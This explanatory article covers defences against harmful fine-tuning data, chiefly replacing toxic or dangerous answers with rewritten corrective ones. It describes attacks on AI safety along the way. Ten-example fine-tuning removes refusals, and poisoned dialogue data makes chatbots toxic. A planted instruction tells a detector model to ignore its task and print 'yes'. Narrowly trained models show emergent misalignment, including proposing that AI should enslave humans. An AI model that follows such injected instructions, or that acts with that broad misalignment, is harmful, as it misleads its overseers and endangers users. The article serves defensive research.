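# Replacing harmful training examples with generated corrective ones

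## What can a developer do with a harmful example found in the training data?

After a large language model has been trained on a vast body of text, developers fine-tune it for a particular use by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often conversations. These conversations come from web forums, chat logs, contractors and public repositories, and some may contain insults, dangerous medical advice or code with security holes. A model trained on such harmful examples tends to produce similar content.

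A developer can delete the harmful examples, or keep the prompt of each one and have a second language model, the rewriter, write a better answer to train on. The result is a corrective example. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) call such examples "healing data" in *Optimus*, a defence for chatbots first posted in 2025 as TuneShield. They found that replacing toxic answers left chatbots less toxic than deleting the examples did. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found that replacement also worked better than deletion for a broader kind of misbehaviour. It is less settled why replacement works better.

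### What fine-tuning does to a model

In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the answer that the model ought to give. Write $u_i$ for the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and $a_i$ for the answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible over the $m$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid u_i)$$

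Here $p_\theta(a_i \mid u_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is good, so the model is trained to imitate every answer in the dataset. An insult that a well-behaved model would hardly ever produce changes the weights more, at least at first, than a polite reply it would have given anyway.

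Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this means training up to 10,000 times fewer parameters. Training fewer parameters does not protect against misalignment. Epifano cites earlier work in which an adapter of the smallest possible size, on a single layer, made a model broadly misaligned.

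Very few harmful examples can damage a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's open chat model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples for five weight updates. They took this as a sign that safety training changes a model fairly superficially. Later work is consistent with this. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a model that answers harmful requests may still represent them internally as harmful, so fine-tuning could be breaking the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

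Training examples can also affect a model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the weights. In models trained on insecure code, the gradients of the insecure examples resembled those of unrelated harmful outputs. This resemblance distinguished insecure code from closely matched secure code with an AUC of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training shifted the model's internal activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. Both results are correlations, so they support but don't prove the idea that many kinds of bad behaviour share some internal mechanisms.

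### Three kinds of harm

Toxicity is the plainest kind of harm. Cheruvu and colleagues measure it with the response toxicity rate (RTR), the percentage of a chatbot's test responses that a classifier labels toxic. They put 12,000 offensive exchanges into a training set of 40,000 and fine-tuned three models on it. In conversations with toxic openings, Llama-2-Chat's RTR was 50.8%, compared with 8.8% after training on clean data. For BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, it was 14.2%, compared with 4.6%. On ordinary openings the RTR stayed near zero, so a developer who tested the poisoned chatbot only with small talk would not notice the problem. The true rates are probably higher, because the team tuned the classifier to avoid false alarms and it catches only about 60% of toxic responses.

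A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can lose that behavior when it is fine-tuned. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than 20 cents, and then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions. The share of answers that received the worst possible score from a GPT-4 judge rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss of refusals after fine-tuning Google's Gemma-2-2B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on ten examples, and the larger Qwen model was no more resistant. Refusals can also weaken when the training data contains no visibly harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions, the share of worst-scored answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A small subset of such data seems to be responsible, but the examples in it look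 benign, so a developer can't correct them until someone identifies them.

In emergent misalignment (EM), training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to misbehaviour on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice to users with everyday complaints. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

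Emergent misalignment (EM) is different from losing the tendency to refuse. The insecure-code models mostly still refused openly harmful requests, while models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests showed no comparable broad misalignment. In a control experiment that is particularly relevant to correcting answers, the user asked for the same insecure code for a reason such as teaching, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent an answer implies matters as well as its content. They also discuss evidence that narrow training strengthens an internal "toxic persona" feature, though they regard the cause as an open question.

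Measuring EM takes a fixed set of open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model. Betley and colleagues used eight main questions. Epifano uses 56 and samples 20 answers to each, which makes 1,120 answers per trained model. The judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence, and the EM rate is

$$\text{EM rate} = \frac{\text{answers with coherence above 50 and alignment below 30}}{\text{answers with coherence above 50}}$$

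If 1,000 of the 1,120 answers were coherent and 200 of those scored below 30 for alignment, the EM rate would be 20%. Excluding incoherent answers keeps a merely broken model from being counted as malicious, but the rate alone doesn't show how many answers were excluded. The results seem not to depend heavily on the choice of judge, since the alignment scores from two of Epifano's three judges correlated at 0.95.

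### Whom the developer trusts

A defence's threat model lists what an attacker can tamper with. Cheruvu and colleagues assume that the dataset is untrusted, but they trust the base model, the training algorithm and its settings, the machines, and the system that serves the finished chatbot. The defender doesn't know what kind of toxic language the data contains or how much of it there is. Earlier work they cite on chatbots found that an attack could succeed when toxic samples made up 1% of the training set.

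Harmful conversations can enter training data in several ways. An attacker may upload a poisoned dataset to a public repository, or post abuse on a forum that developers later scrape. A supplier may tamper with data it sells. If a chatbot keeps learning from its users, anyone who talks to it can introduce harmful conversations. Often, though, nobody planted them, and they come from ordinary data such as a large sample of Reddit.

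This setting leaves out the important case where the person fine-tuning the model is the adversary, as in the attacks of Qi and colleagues. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could still edit the customer's data before training on it. With open weights, the attacker runs the training, so no one else can correct the data.

### One toxic conversation, five options

Suppose a detector (the classifier or judge model that screens the data) flags a short exchange. One person writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the other replies "I accept that I hate you too." The example comes from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an early study at Facebook AI Research.

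If the developer keeps the exchange, training makes the model more likely to give that reply and, to some extent, to give hostile replies to hostile openings in general.

If a developer deletes the example, the model no longer trains on the bad reply, but it also has no example of how to respond to an abusive user. Xu and colleagues considered this a serious gap. They noted that dialogue models often copy their input, so a model trained on polite conversation may repeat a user's abuse. Deletion also shrinks the training set, and their filter removed 30% of the pre-training data.

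With replacement, the developer keeps the message "I hate everyone" and changes the reply. Xu and colleagues substituted an offer to talk about something else. A present-day rewriter might produce a sentence or two asking what happened and declining to join in the hatred. The model is then trained on the new reply with the same loss function as before.

Dilution leaves the harmful exchange unchanged and adds benign examples elsewhere in the dataset. Its effectiveness varies widely. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals of harmful requests to their 100 harmful examples, the rate of worst-scored answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Refusals address the damage far more directly than small talk would. Betley and colleagues cite work in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixture before emergent misalignment (EM) appeared. Bad medical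 advice seems more potent. Epifano diluted it with an equal amount of ordinary chat and still measured an EM rate of 28.5%. A developer can't count on a safe proportion found for one kind of harm to hold for another.

The last option is to keep the bad reply as an example of what the model should avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and uses a frozen copy of the model to limit how far the trained model drifts. Here the hostile reply would be the rejected answer and the corrective one the preferred answer, so the developer needs a corrective reply before training can begin. An older method, described by Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) in *The Cringe Loss*, doesn't need one. It trains on bad answers token by token, each time drawing an alternative from the model's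 own most likely predictions and teaching the model to rank it above the bad token. The developer doesn't have to write a good answer, but the method relies on the model's top predictions already including an acceptable alternative.

### Before training or after it

Deletion, replacement and dilution all change the dataset before training. If a developer discovers the problem after the model has already learned the harmful behavior, they can retrain it from the start on edited data. They can also give the model a short extra round of training on corrective examples, called corrective replay, which takes less compute.

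Epifano distinguishes these two situations, which call for different comparisons. Experiments on edited data measure how much misalignment the training induces. Repair experiments measure how much remains after further training, and almost any further training may help. Betley and colleagues report that a modest number of benign examples, even from a different narrow domain, noticeably reduced misalignment. Repairing a model with corrections therefore reveals little about their value unless another copy is trained on the same amount of ordinary data for comparison. A low EM rate also doesn't prove that the harm is gone, because the model can still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the harmful training data, which is called conditional misalignment. Cheruvu and colleagues' use of DPO falls between the two situations, because they apply it after fine-tuning but to the same flagged conversations.

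Some defences, such as the one in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), harden the model during its original safety training, before any customer's data exists. The method in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* instead changes the fine-tuning objective to preserve refusals. Both work without anyone having to find the harmful examples, but they can't teach the model the right answers to the prompts in those examples.

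### From stock replies to written ones

Xu and colleagues used an early form of replacement in 2020. They called it "baked-in" safety, because the finished chatbot would need no separate filter. Whenever a classifier flagged either the last message or the reply in a training example, they replaced the reply with a stock response, either an apology beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or a change of subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087.

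They compared this with deletion in models of 400 million parameters, using Reddit conversations as test prompts. A classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies without any safety measure and 5.8% with deletion. Replacing half of the flagged examples with changes of subject and discarding the rest lowered the rate to 0.05%, but the model then changed the subject too often to converse well. Rebalancing the examples in a later round of training fixed this. The model's replies then matched human ones about as well as the filtered model's did, and the classifier flagged 0.2% of them, compared with 6.8% of the filtered model's.

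Baked-in safety worked less well against deliberate provocation. In a larger model, it raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 75.6%, while running the same classifier alongside the chatbot raised it to 87.2%. When people were asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, 60% chose the unmodified one over the one that had learned to apologise. The chatbot that had learned to change the subject did not do significantly worse than the unmodified one on this test.

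Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ProsocialDialog*, objected that canned replies interrupt the conversation and can shut down legitimate talk about race or gender. They instead built a set of 58,000 dialogues with replies written for each conversation. The language model GPT-3 drafted the troubling remarks, partly so that people wouldn't have to write them. Crowdworkers wrote the replies, basing them on explicit rules of thumb such as "You should look out for others". They were told to ask questions first, show empathy and suggest something better.

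There is evidence that the kind of good text also matters. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, steered a language model with a small helper model and varied the helper's training text. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell to 9.9% when the helper was trained on 7,500 lines that explore what another person is feeling. It was 16.8% with the same amount of random non-toxic text and 13.3% with 2.3 million lines of it. Expressions of warmth and concern did no better than random text. The gain came with a loss of fluency, and steering a model's output differs from fine-tuning a chatbot, so the result is at most suggestive for corrective examples.

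Developers moved from handwritten replies to generated ones once models could write acceptable answers. For Llama-2-Chat, released in 2023, Meta had the model answer with a safety instruction in its prompt, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. Cheruvu and colleagues use Llama-2-Chat as their rewriter, asking it for an empathetic and prosocial reply to each flagged conversation, while Epifano has a small Gemini model correct bad medical advice. Cheruvu and colleagues also test their tailored replies against a canned one, which repeats the 2020 apology word for word.

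## How is a harmful conversation turned into a corrective example?

In Optimus, Cheruvu and colleagues' defence for chatbots, a detector first searches the fine-tuning data for toxic conversations. A rewriter then replaces the toxic replies, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the edited data. Finally, direct preference optimization (DPO) steers the chatbot further from the toxic replies. Other methods skip some of these steps or edit a different part of the data.

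### Asking a model whether it is safe to continue

A chat model with safety training usually responds to abuse by refusing to continue. Cheruvu and colleagues use these refusals to detect toxic replies. They show such a model a conversation between two users, including the reply that may be toxic, and instruct it to answer "yes" if it is safe to generate the next turn and "no" if it isn't. This method needs no labelled examples of toxic language.

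The same model may write "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, so the detector uses the probabilities behind the answer. If $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two words, then

$$P(\text{no}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{no}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}$$

and the detector flags the conversation when this is above 0.5. For example, log-probabilities of −1 for "no" and −2 for "yes" give 0.73, so the detector would flag the conversation.

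Small changes in a prompt can alter a language model's answer, so the team had ChatGPT write ten wordings, tested each one, and averaged the results. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat caught 85.8% of offensive conversations and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless ones. Two commercial filters, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 55.3% and 52.1% of offensive conversations, respectively.

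Safety training seems to explain much of this. With the same prompts, Google's Flan-T5, which follows instructions but has no explicit safety training, found only 37.8% of the toxic conversations. OPT-IML, a similar model from Meta, found 72.2% of them but also flagged 63% of the harmless ones. A larger model wasn't necessarily better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat found 72.9% of the toxic conversations, and its results varied widely with the prompt's wording.

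The 2% false-alarm rate may be optimistic because the harmless conversations came from PersonaChat, a dataset of friendly small talk between crowdworkers playing assigned characters. A harder test would include good replies to disturbing messages, such as a kind answer to someone who mentions self-harm. The detector classifies the whole conversation as safe or unsafe to continue, so it might flag these replies because of the subject alone.

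An attacker can also put instructions in a toxic conversation, telling the detector to ignore its task and print "yes". Cheruvu and colleagues place their own instruction after the conversation, so it comes last in the model's input. With this ordering, the attack failed and recall rose by about 3 points. Without this ordering, recall would have fallen by about 38 points.

### Writing the new reply

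Optimus has two ways of replacing a flagged reply. The simpler option is the stock apology that Xu and colleagues used in 2020.

The other option is to have Llama-2-Chat write a reply for the conversation. The prompt gives the model the role of "a prosocial person" joining a conversation between two users. It instructs the model to avoid harmful or biased content and to respond to the last turn in an empathetic and non-judgemental way. Cheruvu and colleagues give the example message "What if we legalize hate crimes?" In a suitable reply, the model declines to promote hate, suggests focusing on respect, and asks whether there is anything else to discuss.

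A stock reply takes no computing time to produce and can't contain a new mistake, but it trains the chatbot to say the same thing to an insult and to a confession of despair. Tailored replies take some computing time. The team generated 2,200 of them in 1.25 hours on two A100 GPUs, or about two seconds each.

The rewriter receives the earlier turns but not the toxic reply. This keeps it from copying the toxicity, but it also means the rewriter can't preserve anything useful in the original, such as a correct fact or the speaker's usual style. That loss hardly matters when the reply is an insult, but it matters more when the reply is a mostly sensible answer with one dangerous recommendation.

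### Why fine-tuning on the edited data may not be enough

Cheruvu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the edited dataset was sometimes enough, but that toxicity could persist when the detector was biased or missed many examples. They attribute this to fine-tuning giving every example equal weight.

In their offensive dataset, 12,000 of the 40,000 conversations are toxic. At a recall of 85.8%, the detector would catch about 10,300 of these and miss about 1,700. Each missed reply counts as much in the loss as each corrective one, so the chatbot would learn to calm some hostile users down and to insult others. If the detector usually failed to recognize one kind of abuse, most of the training examples of that kind would still be toxic.

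DPO uses the detector's flags, which fine-tuning on the edited data discards. Each flagged reply and its correction form a preference pair, so nobody has to compare answers by hand.

### The DPO objective

Let $u$ be the conversation before the flagged reply, $a^+$ the corrective reply and $a^-$ the toxic one. DPO adjusts the chatbot's weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

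$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,a^+,a^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a^+\mid u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a^-\mid u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid u)}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The chatbot in training assigns the probabilities $p_\theta$, and a frozen copy of it, taken just after fine-tuning, assigns $p_{\text{ref}}$. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since DPO began. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which Cheruvu and colleagues set to 0.3, controls how far the chatbot can drift from the frozen copy before the training signal weakens.

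For example, the message "I hate everyone" could have a hostile reply as $a^-$ and a kind question as $a^+$. If the hostile reply has a log-probability of −12 after fine-tuning and the kind one has −20, the hostile reply is about 3,000 times as likely. At the first step the chatbot and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

The direction of the update comes from the gradient of $J$. Write $z$ for the whole expression inside the sigmoid. For one pair,

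$$\nabla_\theta J = \beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a^+\mid u) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a^-\mid u)\big]$$

The first gradient in the brackets raises the probability of the kind reply, and the second, which is subtracted, lowers the probability of the hostile reply. Both have a strength of $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$.

Suppose that after some updates both replies have a log-probability of −17. The kind reply has gained 3 and the hostile one has lost 5, so $z = 0.3 \times (3 + 5) = 2.4$ and $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.92. The push has dropped to about 0.025, a sixth of its initial strength, even though the hostile reply is still as likely as the kind one, because DPO measures how much the log-probabilities have changed since the start, not which reply is currently more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the push would still have about 60% of its initial strength, and the chatbot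 would move further.

In the team's tests, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the share of toxic responses from 10.9% to 7.5% in one setting. The change also made the chatbot slightly worse at predicting ordinary replies, raising its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 5.86 to 6.05.

The objective rewards only the difference between the two changes. If the kind reply's log-probability fell by 2 and the hostile one's fell by 10, $z$ would again be 2.4, even though the kind reply had become less likely. Training can therefore improve the DPO objective while shifting the chatbot towards a reply that is in neither half of the pair.

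### What DPO adds for the missed examples

The flagged toxic replies are no longer in the fine-tuning data, so DPO mostly lowers the probability of replies that the chatbot never trained on. Its benefit has to come from the similarity between the insults the detector caught and those it missed. If they are similar, making the caught ones less likely should make the missed ones less likely too. Cheruvu and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO generalises in this way. With their own detector and tailored replies, the full pipeline reduced the response toxicity rate from 50.8% to 1.2%.

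DPO also makes false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of the 28,000 harmless conversations in the offensive dataset, about 570 good replies would enter the preference data as rejected answers. DPO would then train the chatbot to avoid those replies, whereas deletion would only remove them from the training data.

The additional computing time is modest in absolute terms. For a dataset of 22,000 conversations, 2,200 of them toxic, the whole pipeline took about 4.1 hours on two A100 GPUs, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

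### Correcting the content and keeping the form

Bad advice often has more worth keeping than an insult. It may address the right question at a suitable length and in a helpful tone but get the facts wrong. Epifano therefore gives the rewriter, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both the question and the bad answer.

The replacement must answer the same question for the same situation and be medically accurate and safe. It must keep the original's format and tone and stay within 25% of its length. It must also give substantive advice, not just tell the user to see a doctor.

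These rules prevent some misleading successes. If every correction were a short referral, the model might learn to be brief or evasive, and it would give fewer bad answers only because it answered less often. Xu and colleagues' chatbots had a similar problem when they learned to change the subject too often. When length and format stay roughly constant, a difference in the trained model's behaviour is more likely to come from the content of the corrections.

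Epifano takes the harmful examples from a dataset of bad medical advice with known labels, so no detector is needed. There is also no DPO stage. In the main experiment, the rewriter corrects 1,712 preselected answers, a quarter of the bad ones, and the model then trains on the mixture in the ordinary way. For a second experiment on risky financial advice, Epifano adapted the rewriting prompt to that subject.

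A judge model scored the new answers for relevance to the question and for bad advice. The average bad-advice score fell from 81.0 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. The check accepted or rejected whole batches, so a few faulty corrections remained in the data.

### Cleaning up the prompt

Some earlier work edited the prompt instead of the answer. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied models that continue a given text and tend to follow a toxic opening with a toxic continuation. They argued that existing safety methods worked against the model by steering the text away from the opening, which the model is inclined to match. GeDi, which alters the model's word probabilities as it writes, produced little toxic text, but its output had a perplexity of 200, compared with 41 for the unmodified GPT-2 XL. Text with a perplexity that high is usually hard to read.

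To build its training data, CMD uses a small neural network to score short segments of the opening for toxicity, then masks the worst ones. A second language model fills the gaps with harmless words of similar meaning. In one example, "all the bad shit" becomes "all the bad things". If the result is still toxic or its meaning has changed too much, CMD tries again, up to five times, and then discards the example. The language model writes several continuations of the clean opening, and CMD keeps the one Perspective scores as least toxic.

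Tang and colleagues join the toxic opening, the masked version, the refilled version and the chosen continuation into one long training example. A model trained on these examples learns to clean up an opening by itself before continuing it. They also add a contrastive loss, which pulls the internal representation of the model's output towards the least toxic continuation and away from the toxic ones. This resembles Optimus's use of pairs with DPO, but CMD compares vectors instead of probabilities.

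Models needed this training because they were poor at the task. When Tang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a few worked examples, it found only 12.5% of toxic segments. After CMD training, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic opening was toxic fell from 79% to 6%. The text also became more fluent, with perplexity falling from 55 to 46.

Cleaning the prompt suits text completion better than conversation. In a chat, the hostile part of a message may be what the reply should address. If a model turns "I hate everyone" into something milder before answering, it may miss that the user is upset. CMD also tests continuations for toxicity but not truth, so a polite falsehood can pass.

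### Curating ordinary text to counteract harm

In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) by default leave the harmful examples in the dataset and rewrite a small number of ordinary ones. Their method dilutes the harmful examples with benign ones designed to counteract them. A developer could use it without knowing which examples are harmful. They developed the method because safety datasets are scarce in specialised fields and often differ in style from the developer's own training data.

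The method starts with a list of more than 500 safety-related terms, such as "evidence-based" and "precautionary", extracted from over 300 research papers. GPT-4o then rewrites an ordinary answer to include some of these terms. It produces many versions with different sampling settings, some more predictable and some more varied.

Another GPT-4o scoring step removes any version whose helpfulness has fallen by more than 10% from the original's. Of the remaining versions, the method keeps the three with the highest perplexity for the model being protected and starts the next round from them. Liu and colleagues reason that text the model predicts poorly contains something new for it to learn. The method runs five rounds by default.

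The result can sound rather stiff. The sample answer to "How can AI be utilized?" begins by announcing a helpful, responsible and respectful response, and mentions safe use before any applications.

In the experiments, harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data and curated ones 5%. One attack used openly harmful instructions and answers. The other trained the model to play an "absolutely obedient agent" that follows any order. Developers could train on the curated examples before the attack, mix them into the poisoned data, or use them for further training afterwards. The safety rate is the share of responses to dangerous requests that are safe, measured on about 2,500 requests. Under the openly harmful attack it was as follows:

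| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Dropping the 50% of examples with the highest perplexity | 51.2% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Adding existing safety data | 82.7% | 78.4% | 84.5% |
| Curated text before the attack | 44.6% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Curated text mixed into the poisoned data | 83.6% | 79.6% | 72.2% |
| Curated text after the attack | 91.7% | 93.1% | 87.5% |
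| Curated text at all three stages | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

With the obedient-agent attack, the three-stage defence reached 100% on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o also rated the defended models' answers to ordinary questions as slightly more helpful than the undefended models' answers.

The three-stage results are impressive, but they don't show that curated text is better than ordinary safety data. The fairest comparison mixes each into the poisoned data. In that comparison, curated text was about one point better on Llama and Vicuna and 12 points worse on Mistral. Liu and colleagues did not test safety data at all three stages, and much of the gain seems to come from training again after the attack.

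Their ablation removed one component at a time, which helps to separate these effects. Without the safety phrases, the three-stage defence had a safety rate of only 52.6% on Llama. The undefended model's rate was 15.2%, so rewritten ordinary text and the additional training account for part of the improvement. The safety phrases account for a large part of the rest. Without the helpfulness check, the safety rate was 68.7%, but the model's answers became nearly useless, with a helpfulness score of 1.18 out of 5. No ablation removed the perplexity ranking alone, so it is unclear how much surprising text contributes.

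The experiment also doesn't show how curation compares with finding and deleting only the harmful examples. Its deletion baselines removed examples at random or by perplexity, and both removed harmless examples too.

### One harmful example, corrected in each style

Suppose that a dataset contains the question "My idiot brother burned his hand on the stove. What should I put on it?" The answer is "Rub butter on it and wrap it tightly. That seals in the moisture so it heals faster." This is dangerous advice, since butter holds in the heat. Each method might change the example roughly like this:

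| Method | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimus, stock reply | Unchanged | "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", followed by thanks for talking |
| Optimus, tailored reply | Unchanged | "That sounds painful, and it's kind of you to look after him. How is he doing now?" |
| Epifano | Unchanged | "Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes. That limits the damage, so it heals faster." |
| CMD | "My little brother burned his hand on the stove. What should I put on it?" | A new answer, chosen for its low toxicity |
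| Data to Defense | Unchanged | Unchanged, but an answer elsewhere about watering basil now recommends "evidence-based" plant care |

The stock reply removes the bad advice without replacing it. The tailored reply is warmer, but the instruction to be empathetic doesn't require it to explain how to treat a burn. CMD would remove "idiot" but could still produce the butter advice, because that advice isn't toxic.

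Optimus might not flag the exchange. Cheruvu and colleagues did not test their detector on harmful medical advice, so its recall there is unknown. Of the instructions covered here, only Epifano's explicitly require a correct treatment, and they depend on the rewriter knowing that treatment.

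## Does replacement still work when the detector misses much of the harm?

Optimus usually kept toxicity low even with detectors that missed almost half of the toxic examples. It failed to do so when the detector missed most examples of the most common kind of toxicity. Cheruvu and colleagues say it works even with badly biased detectors, but that claim holds better for some kinds of toxicity than for others.

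### The chatbots and the toxic data

The team fine-tuned three models: BART (a general text model with 140 million parameters), BlenderBot (400 million) and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat. The first two are small by current standards. For training data, the team mixed harmless small talk from PersonaChat with one of two toxic datasets.

The offensive dataset contains insults, threats and hate speech. Some of it comes from Reddit, and some from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot. It made up 30% of the training data. The specialized dataset made up 10%, or 2,200 of 22,000 examples, and its toxicity is harder to recognise without the preceding message. It has three parts:

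- toxicity agreement, where the reply goes along with a toxic message
- biased opinion, where the reply stereotypes a person or group
- risk ignorance, where the reply overlooks a sign of distress, such as talk of self-harm

The team trained each chatbot three times and measured its response toxicity rate (RTR) on 1,000 toxic prompts. A defence met their goal if the RTR was no higher than that of a chatbot trained only on clean data.

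### What deletion leaves behind

Deletion never met that goal. These are the RTRs with each of three detectors choosing what to delete:

| Training data | BlenderBot, offensive | BART, offensive | Llama-2, offensive | BlenderBot, specialized | BART, specialized | Llama-2, specialized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No toxic examples | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Toxic examples kept | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |
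| Deletion, Llama-2-Chat detector | 6.5% | 12.6% | 28.2% | 42.6% | 52.1% | 44.1% |
| Deletion, Perspective | 8.3% | 12.5% | 29.0% | 52.5% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Deletion, OpenAI moderation | 9.6% | 15.1% | 38.0% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 53.0% |

In the specialized results, the Llama-2-Chat detector missed roughly 370 of the 2,200 toxic examples, a recall of about 83%. After deletion, those 370 made up less than 2% of the training data, but the Llama chatbot still gave toxic replies to 44.1% of toxic prompts.

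A likely reason is that PersonaChat contains hardly any toxic messages. After deletion, almost the only replies to toxic messages left are the ones the detector missed, and all of those are bad. Replacement leaves the same 370 bad replies in the data but adds about 1,830 good replies to similar prompts, or about five for every bad one.

Replacement was much more effective. With tailored replies and the same detector, the Llama chatbot's RTR was 7.1% on offensive prompts and 7.6% on specialized ones. DPO lowered these rates further, to 1.2% and 3.2%. All four rates are lower than those of the chatbot trained on clean data, which had no training examples of how to answer abuse.

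Most of the improvement came from replacement. Using DPO without first replacing the toxic replies in the fine-tuning data gave an RTR of 30.87% on specialized prompts, which was lower than with deletion but about four times the rate with replacement alone. DPO helped more when the detector was weak. With Perspective as the detector, it lowered the RTR on specialized prompts from 16.9% to 7.7%.

Longer DPO training also helped. In one series of tests with Perspective, the RTR was 15.7% after one pass through the preference pairs, 11.9% after two and 7.5% after three. With a learning rate ten times lower, it was still 18.9% after three passes. A developer who uses cautious settings may therefore gain little from adding DPO.

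The classifier used to measure these rates catches only about 60% of toxic replies. If it caught the same share in every condition and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 50.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 85%, and 1.2% to about 2%. The ranking of the methods would stay the same.

That assumption may overstate how well replacement works. The team trained the classifier on the same kinds of toxic text they used in the attack and, for the tests of tailored replacement, added generated corrective replies to its training data. This should stop the classifier from flagging a kind reply merely for mentioning hate. But it may also make the classifier less likely to flag anything written in the style of a correction, including a gentle reply that agrees with something it shouldn't.

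### Stock replies and tailored replies

The stock apology usually produced less toxicity than replies written for each conversation. With the full pipeline, including DPO, the Llama chatbot had these RTRs:

| Detector | Offensive, stock | Offensive, tailored | Specialized, stock | Specialized, tailored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Perspective | 0.8% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
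| OpenAI moderation | 2.8% | 15.4% | 6.8% | 9.7% |

Small differences in this table probably mean little. Cheruvu and colleagues report an RTR of 7.7% in their main results and 10.9% in a later analysis of DPO settings, for what appears to be the same setup with Perspective and tailored replies. The 12.6-point gap for offensive prompts with OpenAI's detector is more likely to be meaningful. That result is also the only one in the table that misses the team's goal, since a chatbot trained on clean data had an RTR of 8.8%.

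A stock reply is probably easier to learn because it is the same sentence every time. A few thousand copies could be enough to train the chatbot to give that reply to new toxic prompts, including the kinds the detector missed. A tailored reply depends on the message, so the chatbot has to learn something more complicated from the same number of examples.

A stock reply gets full credit on RTR for being harmless, even when it is a poor answer. If someone hints at suicide, the stock apology is not toxic, but it is close to the failure the team calls risk ignorance. Stock replies are therefore a strong choice if the aim is only to stop insults, but they are much less suitable for a companion or support chatbot, where the content of the reply matters most. When the detector was good, tailored replies did about as well as stock replies on toxicity, so improving the detector reduces the extra toxicity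 that comes with choosing tailored replies.

The commercial detectors' recall doesn't fully explain the results either. Perspective caught slightly fewer offensive examples than OpenAI's service, but the chatbot trained using Perspective's flags was less toxic. The two services may have missed different kinds of examples.

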